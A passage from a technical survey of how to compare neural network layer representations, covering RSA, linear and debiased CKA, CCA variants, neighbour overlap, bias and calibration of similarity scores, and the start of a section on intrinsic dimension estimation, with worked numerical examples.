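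- *Mahalanobis distance* first rescales the space so that noise is equally large in every direction. An ordinary network has no noise to measure. Using the covariance of the representations instead would make the distance ignore every invertible linear map.

In step 4, a linear (Pearson) correlation is 1 only if the distances in one layer are a straight-line function of those in the other. A rank correlation is 1 whenever both layers order the pairs the same way from closest to farthest. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal used Spearman's rank correlation. Nili and colleagues also recommend ranks, because a brain scanner may distort distances in a nonlinear way. This reason is weaker for networks because researchers can read their activations exactly. Ranks are still useful when a few distances are extreme, but they don't detect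 changes that keep the order the same.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues start from inner products between inputs instead of distances. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, with each column shifted so that its mean is zero. The table XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in one layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is treated as one long list of numbers. It simplifies to

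CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner product of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, so comparing all pairs of inputs turns out to be the same as comparing all pairs of units. CKA is 0 when no unit of one layer correlates with any unit of the other. It is 1 when the two clouds of points have the same shape.

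Permutations, translations, orthogonal maps and uniform scaling do not change linear CKA, but other invertible linear maps can. Kornblith and colleagues also considered mutual information between layers, which no invertible linear map changes, but judged it not useful for comparing layers.

CKA gives much more weight to directions with large variance, so two layers can score high even if they differ in many low-variance directions. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 20, and each also has 50 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The shared direction holds only 29% of each layer's variance (20 out of 70). But CKA squares the variances, so the score is 400 / (400 + 50), or 0.89.

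### A layer that stretches one axis

Four inputs sit at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3. The columns already have mean zero. The matrix XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 4, and YᵀX has 12 and 4, with zeros elsewhere. So

CKA = (12² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(36² + 4²)) = 160 / 204.9 = 0.78

Other measures give different scores for the same layer:

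| Measure | After a rotation | After the stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, linear correlation | 1 | 0.59 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.87 |
| Labellings that a linear probe can separate | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

There are 16 ways to label four inputs with two classes. A straight line can separate the classes in all of them except exclusive-or and the same labelling with the classes swapped, and neither the rotation nor the stretch changes this.

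CKA scores have no natural unit, so 0.78 does not mean that 78% of anything survived. CKA alone also can't distinguish a harmless rescaling from a loss of information. Stretching this axis tenfold gives a score of 0.71, and no stretch of it, however large, can lower the score below 0.707. A layer that deletes the second coordinate also scores 0.707 against the original. A probe can still tell (1, 1) from (1, −1) after the tenfold stretch, but not after the deletion.

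### Why not ignore every linear map?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) would give the stretched layer a perfect score. It finds a weighted sum of units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the weights can take any values, CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

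The earlier theorem about wide layers therefore applies to CCA, which can always find perfect correlations between two layers whose representations are linearly independent. Geometrically, ignoring all linear maps amounts to rescaling the cloud of points until it varies equally in every direction it occupies. If *n* points occupy *n* − 1 directions, the most they can, this rescaling makes every pair of points equally far apart. Every such layer then has the same dissimilarity matrix, so comparing the matrices can't distinguish the layers.

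One remedy, SVCCA, drops the directions with the least variance before applying CCA. Another, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to the sums that account for more of a layer's activations. Linear CKA can be written as a form of CCA that weights each pair of directions by their variances.

To compare these measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was the layer at the same position. Random guessing would be right about a tenth of the time.

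| Measure | Correct matches |
| --- | --- |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| CKA's numerator without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The large gap between CKA and its own numerator is worth noticing. Without the normalisation, layers with large activations score highly against everything.

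The gap between CKA and CCA was specific to this kind of network. In transformers, where all layers have the same width, every measure did better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. Even there, CCA did not detect differences in scale between attention and feed-forward outputs. The test shows that CKA can find the matching layer in another network, but a layer profile also requires that a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 reflect a bigger change than a fall from 0.9 to 0.85, which the test does not establish.

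### When RSA and CKA coincide

The two methods grew up in different fields and usually give different numbers, but Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that they are largely the same once RSA includes a centering step. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs *i* and *j* depends only on inner products:

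Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where K is the table of inner products. Now center the distance table by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. The first two terms vanish, and what remains is −2 times the centered inner-product table. A constant factor doesn't affect a cosine, so RSA equals linear CKA exactly if the analyst

- uses squared Euclidean distances,
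- centers both distance tables in this way,
- compares them by cosine.

In the stretch example, the cosine between the two tables of squared distances is 0.91 before centering. After centering, it is 0.78, which is the CKA score.

Ordinary RSA skips the centering, which can change the result a lot. Suppose one layer places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9). CKA is 0, the cosine without centering is 1/3, and the usual linear correlation is −1. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that the uncentered cosine cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in a plane, so that version of RSA gives a positive similarity even for layers that are as different as possible. Subtracting the average distance, as a linear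 correlation does, is not the same as centering rows and columns. Whether RSA should always include the centering is unresolved, and the proof does not cover rank correlations.

The equivalence extends to nonlinear CKA, which replaces inner products with another similarity function. A common choice, the RBF kernel, falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

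The matching distance is 2 − 2k, which grows with the true distance but levels off at 2. The bandwidth σ sets how soon it levels off. With a small σ, all pairs beyond a short range count as about equally far apart, so the score depends mostly on which inputs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

### What the distance means for linear readout

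CKA has a direct connection to probing. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, imagine a decoder that computes a weighted sum of a layer's units, Xw, to match a target *z*, which assigns one number to each of *n* inputs. The decoder's weights maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term increases with agreement between the decoder's output and the target. The second penalizes large outputs, large weights, or both, depending on the matrix G. The best decoder's output is K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

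Now draw the target at random, with independent numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, and train one decoder on each layer. Harvey and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the two outputs is

E‖Xw − Yv‖² = ‖K_X − K_Y‖²

where *v* holds the weights of the second layer's decoder. If only the weights cost anything, K_X is CKA's table of inner products up to a constant. The unnormalised distance between the tables is therefore the average difference between what linear decoders would read from the two layers, over random tasks. CKA itself is the average agreement between those decoders, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If only the output costs anything, the same calculation gives a version of CCA instead. Charging for both gives ridge regression, a standard kind of penalised probe.

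For the stretched layer, each decoder passes on the part of the target that lies along each axis, multiplied by a gain:

| What the decoder pays for | Gains before the stretch | Gains after the stretch | Average squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output only (CCA) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Output and weights equally (ridge regression) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Weights only (CKA) | 1 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 64 |

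So the old disagreement over which linear maps to ignore is also a disagreement about whether to penalize large weights in a decoder. Stretching an axis makes it easier to read if large weights are penalized, but otherwise doesn't change what the decoder can read.

The result is a limited guide to what a probe will find, because it averages equally over random targets, which are mostly meaningless labellings of the inputs. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.89, if a property varied along one of the 50 unshared directions, a linear decoder could read it from one layer but not the other. The formula also compares the decoders on the inputs they were trained on, so the result does not cover generalisation to new inputs. Harvey and colleagues also give a version for a chosen distribution of tasks, and formulas for the tasks on which the two layers agree most and least.

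They also relate this distance to the *Procrustes distance*, the distance that remains after rotating one cloud onto the other as closely as possible. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders differ little on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between K_X and K_Y lies in a few directions, so Procrustes is the stricter measure.

In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the unnormalised distance itself, partly because it has an unbiased estimator and CKA does not. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when comparing many layers at once. But it increases when a layer's activations get larger, so it doesn't separate changes in scale from changes in shape.

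### Reading a similarity grid

To compare all the layers of a network, researchers compute CKA for every pair and draw the results as a grid, usually with brighter colors for higher scores. This is a made-up grid for five layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
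| Layer 3 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Layer 4 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Layer 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1. Layers 2 to 4 form a block of high scores, so they arrange the inputs in nearly the same way, at least along their largest directions. The arrangement changes abruptly at the edges of the block. If it changed steadily across the network, the scores would fall gradually with distance from the diagonal.

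The entries next to the diagonal give a layer profile: 0.60, 0.97, 0.98, 0.55. A low value means a large change between neighbouring layers. The profile is easier to plot than the whole grid, but it can miss slow drift. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees. Five such steps in the same direction add up to 90 degrees, where CKA is 0. The profile can therefore stay at 0.95 even when the first and last layers have a CKA of 0, and only the grid would show this.

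Kornblith and colleagues used grids to find layers that contributed nothing useful. They made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further increases lowered it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of linear probes also stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This is good evidence that the later layers contributed nothing useful, because probes measure something different from CKA.

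Other patterns come from the architecture, such as the checkerboard in the grid for a 62-layer ResNet. Activations recorded after each residual addition resembled one another, while activations from inside the blocks did not. An adjacent-layer profile that alternated between the two kinds would zigzag even if the residual stream changed smoothly, so it's better to draw a separate grid for each kind.

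A grid can also have one network's layers as rows and another's as columns. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different depths this way, the extra layers of the deeper network appeared to fit between the layers of the shallower one.

### Blocks that come from a few inputs

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that in experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large block of layers with similar representations emerged as networks became wider or deeper relative to the size of the dataset. The layers in the block shared one dominant direction of variation, which passed from layer to layer. The block was different in every trained network, although other features were similar across networks.

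Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of inputs with similar image statistics. These images dominated the geometry of every layer in the block. The images and the statistic they shared could change with the random seed. The block formed early in training, but the images responsible for it kept changing substantially.

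A single input with a very long representation can make CKA high. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs has a representation of length 100, while the other 999 representations have length 1, average to zero and are at right angles to it. The long representation contributes about 100⁴, or 100 million, to the squared size of the inner-product table, and the others together contribute at most 999², or about 1 million. If two layers both fit this description and the same input has the long representation in each, CKA between them is at least 0.99, even if they arrange the other 999 inputs in unrelated ways.

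The long input would barely affect RSA with a rank correlation, because it takes part in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%. A block that appears with CKA but not with rank-based RSA is therefore a warning that a few inputs with long representations may be producing it. A researcher can also remove those inputs and compute the grid again. If the block disappears, the layers inside it may still be changing how they represent the other inputs.

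Nguyen and Raghu think the block reflects real statistics of the dataset, and the layers do preserve that dominant direction. But this doesn't mean that the layers inside the block do nothing.

### Overlap between nearest neighbours

Another way to limit the influence of a few extreme inputs is to compare only which inputs lie close together. For each input, the analyst finds its *k* nearest neighbours in one layer and its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, and counts how many are the same:

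overlap = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

The result is 1 if every input keeps all its neighbours. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a close variant called k-NN Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two lists combined. If *k* is 10 and five neighbours match, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33, so studies that use different versions are not directly comparable. Another variant also accounts for the order of the shared neighbours. Acevedo and colleagues' comparison of English and Italian sentences was also based on whether neighbours stay neighbours.

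Neighbour overlap and CKA respond to different changes. If a layer moves two tight clusters ten times farther apart, every input keeps its neighbours and the overlap stays at 1, while CKA may change a lot. If a layer shuffles the inputs within each cluster, the overlap drops sharply and CKA hardly changes. In the stretch example with *k* = 2, the overlap is 1 because each corner's two nearest neighbours are still the adjacent corners. In a denser cloud, the same stretch would change many neighbours because points that differ mostly along the first axis would move apart.

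*k* sets what counts as local, as the bandwidth does in nonlinear CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes CKA with a small-bandwidth RBF kernel as emphasising local similarity. In the layer-matching test, reducing the bandwidth from 0.4 to 0.2 times the median distance between inputs lowered the share of correct matches from 99.1% to 80.6%. At least in those convolutional networks, fine local structure seems to indicate a layer's position less reliably than the overall arrangement does.

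## Sampling error and other distortions in similarity scores

A similarity score between two layers depends on which inputs the researcher chose, so RSA and CKA have sampling errors too. These errors are much easier to control than errors in estimates of mutual information. But the most common form of CKA is biased, and in wide layers the bias can make unrelated representations look alike. Even a perfectly estimated score can mislead researchers about what a network computes.

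### How fast the error shrinks

Xiong and colleagues worked out the sampling error of the *centered kernel distance*, the unnormalised counterpart of CKA. They divide each layer's centered table of inner products by the number of units. The squared distance is the average squared difference between two layers' tables over all possible inputs, not just the sample.

Computing this directly from a sample gives a value that is too high on average. The calculation includes pairs in which an input meets itself or a unit meets itself, and these comparisons come out large whatever the layers do. Xiong and colleagues leave them out, which makes the estimate correct on average. If the *n* inputs and the *d*₁ and *d*₂ units are random draws, the variance of the estimate is at most

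C (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/*n* + 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂

Here CKD is the true distance and C depends on how extreme the activations get. The error shrinks at the same rate for photographs as for much simpler inputs, because the rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space. By contrast, the number of samples needed to estimate the mutual information between the input and a noisy layer grows exponentially with the layer's width.

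Under the same formula, adding inputs eventually does little to reduce ε. With 100 units per layer, ε falls only from 0.021 with 1,000 inputs to 0.020 with 10,000. This limit matters most for brain recordings, which capture only a few of the neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, and if they care only about those units, only the 1/*n* term should remain.

Xiong and colleagues did not try to make C tight, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks but can't serve as an error bar. They recommend getting error bars by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance on many random resamples of the inputs and units and measuring the spread of the results.

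CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another generally gives a biased result. No unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so researchers who want a score that ignores scale have to deal with bias in the estimate.

### Unrelated layers can score 0.80

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, shows that ordinary CKA rises with the width of the layers even if the layers are unrelated. In the simplest case, two layers have *d* units each and all activations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true CKA is 0.

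CKA is the cosine between the two layers' tables of inner products. On the diagonal, where each input meets itself, every entry is close to *d* in both tables. Away from the diagonal, the entries are random numbers of typical size √*d*, and their products across the two tables average out to about zero. The diagonal therefore supplies nearly the whole numerator, *n* × *d*². The squared size of each table is about *n* × *d*² from the diagonal plus *n*² × *d* from the rest, so

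CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

| Units per layer | Inputs | Expected CKA | Expected overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Neighbour overlap has a much lower null baseline because two random sets of *k* neighbours share an average fraction of *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of width. RSA compares only pairs of different inputs, so it excludes the diagonal. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width. CCA's average correlation, however, peaked when the number of units was close to the number of inputs.

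The bias remains when the layers are related. If the true CKA in this setting is *c*, the expected score for *n* inputs and layers of *d* units is about (*d* + *nc*)/(*d* + *n*). With 1,000 inputs and a true value of 0.25, layers of 512 units score about 0.50 and layers of 4,096 units about 0.85. In a network whose layers get wider with depth, uncorrected scores could therefore wrongly suggest that the representations change less and less from layer to layer.

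### Why real activations behave differently

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes the bias smaller. The same calculation with unequal variances replaces *d* with an effective number of directions,

*d*ₑ = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If all variances are equal, *d*ₑ = *d*. If one of 4,096 directions instead has half the total variance and the others share the rest equally, *d*ₑ is about 4, and the expected score for two unrelated layers of this kind drops from 0.80 to 0.004. The simple formula *d*/(*n* + *d*) is therefore close to a worst case for a given width.

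However, the bias is not necessarily negligible in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of pretrained vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images and measured how high a score chance alone could produce. This threshold rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. The effective number of directions can also change from layer to layer, so the bias may vary with depth even in a transformer whose layers all have the same width.

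*Debiased CKA* removes most of this inflation by setting the diagonals to zero and correcting for the centering in both the numerator and the denominator. It is still a ratio, so it is not strictly unbiased. For unrelated layers, it fluctuates around zero and can be slightly negative.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It estimates the null baseline from the data:

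1. Compute the score *s* for the two activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match the other's, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

Shuffling destroys the relationship between the layers but preserves each layer's own geometry, including any unequal variances. In the example with 4,096 units and a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score is about 0.853 and the threshold is slightly above 0.804. The calibrated score is then close to (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25, the true value. In the experiments, calibrated CKA also agreed closely with debiased CKA. Unlike debiasing, shuffling works for measures for which nobody has derived a correction. It is also fast: 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per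 pair of layers for linear CKA.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as many frames from each of a few recordings, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

### The best of many layer pairs

Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This adds a second kind of inflation, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so deeper networks can look more alike simply because more pairs are compared.

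Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 2 to 128 layers of unrelated random data, and the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not prevent this. The calibration has to repeat the whole analysis each time, applying a single shuffle to all layers of one network, recomputing the score for every pair of layers and recording the highest.

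They applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. The test used 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Afterwards it fell to 0.45 for CKA but stayed at 0.84 for neighbour overlap. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance. Calibration removed most of the evidence that overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve, but the evidence for shared neighbourhoods remained.

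Choosing each model's best layer can widen its lead over a baseline. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used RSA to test how well 27 representations of speech reproduce the arrangement of vowels that phoneticians measure from the sound itself. Pretrained models beat simple spectral features, but 46% of their reported margin came from choosing each model's best layer, while the spectral features have only one layer.

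A profile of similarity scores between neighbouring layers in one network reports every score, so it involves no such choice. The problem returns when a researcher picks the layer most similar to something else.

### Testing for no change

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all. Neighbouring layers of one network nearly always are, because one is a function of the other. Researchers studying layers need to know whether anything changed between them, and they can't determine that from a calibrated score far above zero.

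If every unit in an ordinary network is recorded, a CKA below 1 by more than rounding error shows that the geometry changed on that sample of inputs. Almost every layer changes the geometry, so it is more useful to ask how large the change is and whether it is larger at one layer than at another. Bootstrapping over inputs can give intervals for the size of the change and for the difference between layers. The score between the same layer in two networks trained from different random initial weights could also serve as a baseline, since it shows how much geometry varies when the task and architecture stay the same.

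A statistical test is necessary when the units are only a sample, because two samples from the same layer would differ slightly. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is zero or close to it, and recommend a permutation test or the related wild bootstrap. The permutation test would probably have to exchange units between the two layers, because shuffling inputs simulates unrelated layers rather than unchanged ones. Units in neighbouring layers of one network are also not independent draws, so a test that assumes independence would be approximate at best.

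### A few large coordinates

Adding inputs reduces sampling error, but a similarity score can still miss important changes or exaggerate unimportant ones. Khaous and Wisniewski describe two earlier studies that found these problems. In 2021, Ding and colleagues altered representations in ways that independent evidence showed would change what a network computes, and found that only some measures detected the changes. In 2023, Davari and colleagues showed that they could make CKA take arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes.

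Very large activations, like those that Li and Subramani found in a Qwen model, are one way for this to happen. Suppose two layers have 4,096 units each, and 4,095 of them have variance 1 and no relationship to anything in the other layer. The last unit has a standard deviation of 20, and a residual connection carries it from one layer to the next unchanged. With unlimited inputs,

CKA = 400² / (400² + 4,095) = 0.975

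This one unit has about 9% of each layer's variance and produces the entire score. Without it, CKA would be 0.

Ranks offer less protection against a few large units than against a few inputs with long representations, because a large unit contributes to the distance between every pair of inputs. It makes sense to compute the profile with and without the largest units to see how much it depends on them. A large but constant unit has no effect on CKA, because centering removes it. Cosine distances don't involve centering, so with them the same unit makes all representations point in nearly the same direction.

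### Features that take up little variance

The same weighting can hide a feature that the network depends on. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, using simple linear readouts from the same layer. In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

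CKA turns this 10 to 1 ratio into 100 to 1. Suppose the easy feature has variance 50 along one direction, the hard feature has variance 5 along another, and 45 further directions have variance 1 each. If the next layer deleted only the easy feature, its CKA with this layer would be 0.17. If it deleted only the hard feature, CKA would be 0.995, even though the network could no longer do half of its job. A probe for the hard feature would detect the loss, but only if the researcher already knew to look for it.

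RSA gave similarly misleading results in the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other.

Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance, which partly explains the gap. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other part of the explanation is that a nonlinear feature such as exclusive-or can have several internal solutions that no linear map turns into one another, so different networks may spread it over different directions.

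Ignoring variance altogether isn't a good remedy, because many directions in a layer are noise. In this network, the output depended on only two of them. Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that these comparisons are useless. The easy feature does drive the network's behavior, and networks that share it look alike because they share a computation. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that two systems have something in common, but weak evidence that they match completely.

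### Same function, different geometry

Representational similarity can also be completely independent of the function a network computes, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and for most tasks a huge number of weight combinations produce the same optimal outputs. The paper derives formulas for all of these combinations.

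The training data fully determine the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer if the solution either keeps its weights as small as possible or minimises the hidden activations together with the output weights, though the similarities differ somewhat between the two. Other solutions can arrange the hidden representations in almost any way. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, one perfect solution arranged them in the shape of an elephant. When Braun and colleagues moved at random through such solutions, RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

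For example, a hidden layer might have two units, with the output depending only on the first. Multiplying the second unit's activations by 100 doesn't change the output, but that unit then determines nearly all the distances in the layer.

The hidden activations of a nonlinear network can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

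These solutions were made on purpose, so it matters whether ordinary training would ever produce them. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules them out, but requiring good generalization or robustness to noisy inputs does not. In the two-unit example, a small random error in the second unit's output weight, which should be zero, is multiplied by activations 100 times larger than before. A network that has to tolerate such errors must keep its unused activations small, which leaves it with the task-specific arrangement. The ReLU network had such an arrangement after ordinary training from small initial weights, and gradient descent often seems to favor solutions with small weights. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency that needs checking in each case.

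The gap between similarity and function also affects predictions about further training. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can have identical representations and still require unrelated changes to the final layer. In one experiment that kept the prompts the same and changed only the words for the answers, activation similarity identified the best source task for transfer 20% of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the model's errors identified it 66.7% of the time.

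### Stimuli that hide a difference

Two layers can respond to different features and still get a high similarity score if those features are correlated in the chosen inputs. For example, one layer might arrange pictures by color and the next by type of object. If the pictures show green frogs, green lizards and red cars, both layers will put the frogs near the lizards and far from the cars.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case. They trained one image classifier on normal photographs in ten classes and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. They placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the first network's representations also had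 pixels far apart in the image.

On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixels were missing or their positions did not follow the first network's geometry. The same method worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

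Pixels are unlikely to be placed like this by accident, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories have a similar structure. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes and ships in all of these, so systems that use different features may still arrange the classes similarly. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Their test is easy to repeat with two layers. If the layers rely on different features, their representations should no longer be similar on inputs where those features vary independently.

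Even without a deliberate confound, the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski imagined analysts who each select five English vowel categories at random. The gap between pretrained models and spectral features would differ by an average of 0.146 between two analysts, although the gap was only 0.0545. The number of categories had no measurable effect. But RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. These fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when Khaous and Wisniewski left out the untrained control networks.

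Rankings of the representations were more stable than the gaps between them. With 14 categories, the rankings of the 27 representations from two random selections had a correlation of 0.93. With five categories and only the trained models and spectral features, the correlation was 0.31. A layer profile based on a handful of categories may therefore be unreliable, and repeating the analysis on a second set of inputs with a different composition is a more demanding check than switching from RSA to CKA.

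### When similarity does reflect function

These failures don't make the scores arbitrary. In the vowel study, pretrained speech models had a median score of 0.90 against the known acoustic arrangement, while the same kinds of networks with random weights scored 0.50, so training had clearly moved the representations towards that arrangement.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave networks little room to differ. They prove that if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's values into another's at two neighbouring layers, then every unit the task uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. A ReLU unit counts as used if it switches on for some inputs and off for others and the next layer depends on its output. The proof works because each such unit puts a kink in the network's response that a linear map cannot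 remove. They also prove that two networks of this kind that match linearly at the last layer match at the earlier ones too. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little on hard enough tasks.

The theorem guarantees less when the networks have more spare capacity. If the task needs at least 300 units in a layer of 1,000, the theorem guarantees counterparts for only 30% of the layer. Braun and colleagues could rearrange their networks because the networks had capacity the task did not need, so the two results are compatible. The theorem also allows each ReLU unit to have its own scale, and CKA changes when some units grow more than others, so two networks could satisfy the theorem completely and still have a CKA well below 1.

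Researchers comparing layers within one trained network mostly risk misinterpreting the score. The weights are fixed, and a well-estimated score correctly describes how the geometry changes from one layer to the next. However, a small change in geometry does not imply a small change in what the network can do, because the layer may have dropped a low-variance feature that the output needs.

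## Estimating intrinsic dimension layer by layer

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a layer's representations vary. It describes one layer at a time, whereas RSA and CKA always compare two. Plotting it across layers is meant to show whether a network spreads its inputs over more directions or gathers them into fewer.

### Why principal components overcount

A sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll has an intrinsic dimension of 2, like any curved sheet. Its intrinsic dimension would still be 2 if it curled through a space of 4,096 dimensions.

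Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to count directions. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they account for, and the analyst counts how many it takes to reach, say, 90% of the total. This works for a flat sheet, but a rolled sheet extends in three directions, so PCA can give 3 instead of 2.

The error can be much larger. Suppose a single number *t* runs from 0 to 2π and is represented by the 100 coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t* and so on up to sin 50*t*. The points form a closed curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But all 100 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so PCA needs 90 components to reach 90% of the variance.

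### Dimension as a growth rate

On an evenly filled sheet, doubling the radius of a small circle multiplies the number of points inside it by 4. On a line the factor is 2, and in *d* dimensions it is 2ᵈ. The *pointwise dimension* turns this growth rate into a definition. Let P(x, r) be the probability that a random input's representation lies within distance r of the point x. Then, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) write it in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*,

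d(x) = limit of log P(x, r) / log r, as r → 0

If P(x, r) equals *c* times rᵈ, then log P(x, r) is log *c* + *d* log r. As r shrinks, log *c* becomes negligible next to log r, so the ratio of log P(x, r) to log r approaches *d*. Curvature does not affect this limit, because a small enough piece of a curved sheet is almost flat.

Intrinsic dimension is defined locally, so different groups of inputs, such as photographs of different classes, can have different dimensions. Most studies still report one number per layer.

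With real data, r cannot go to zero, because a small enough ball around a data point contains no other points. Estimators therefore use the smallest balls that contain other points, whose radii are the distances to the nearest neighbours.

### Two distances per input

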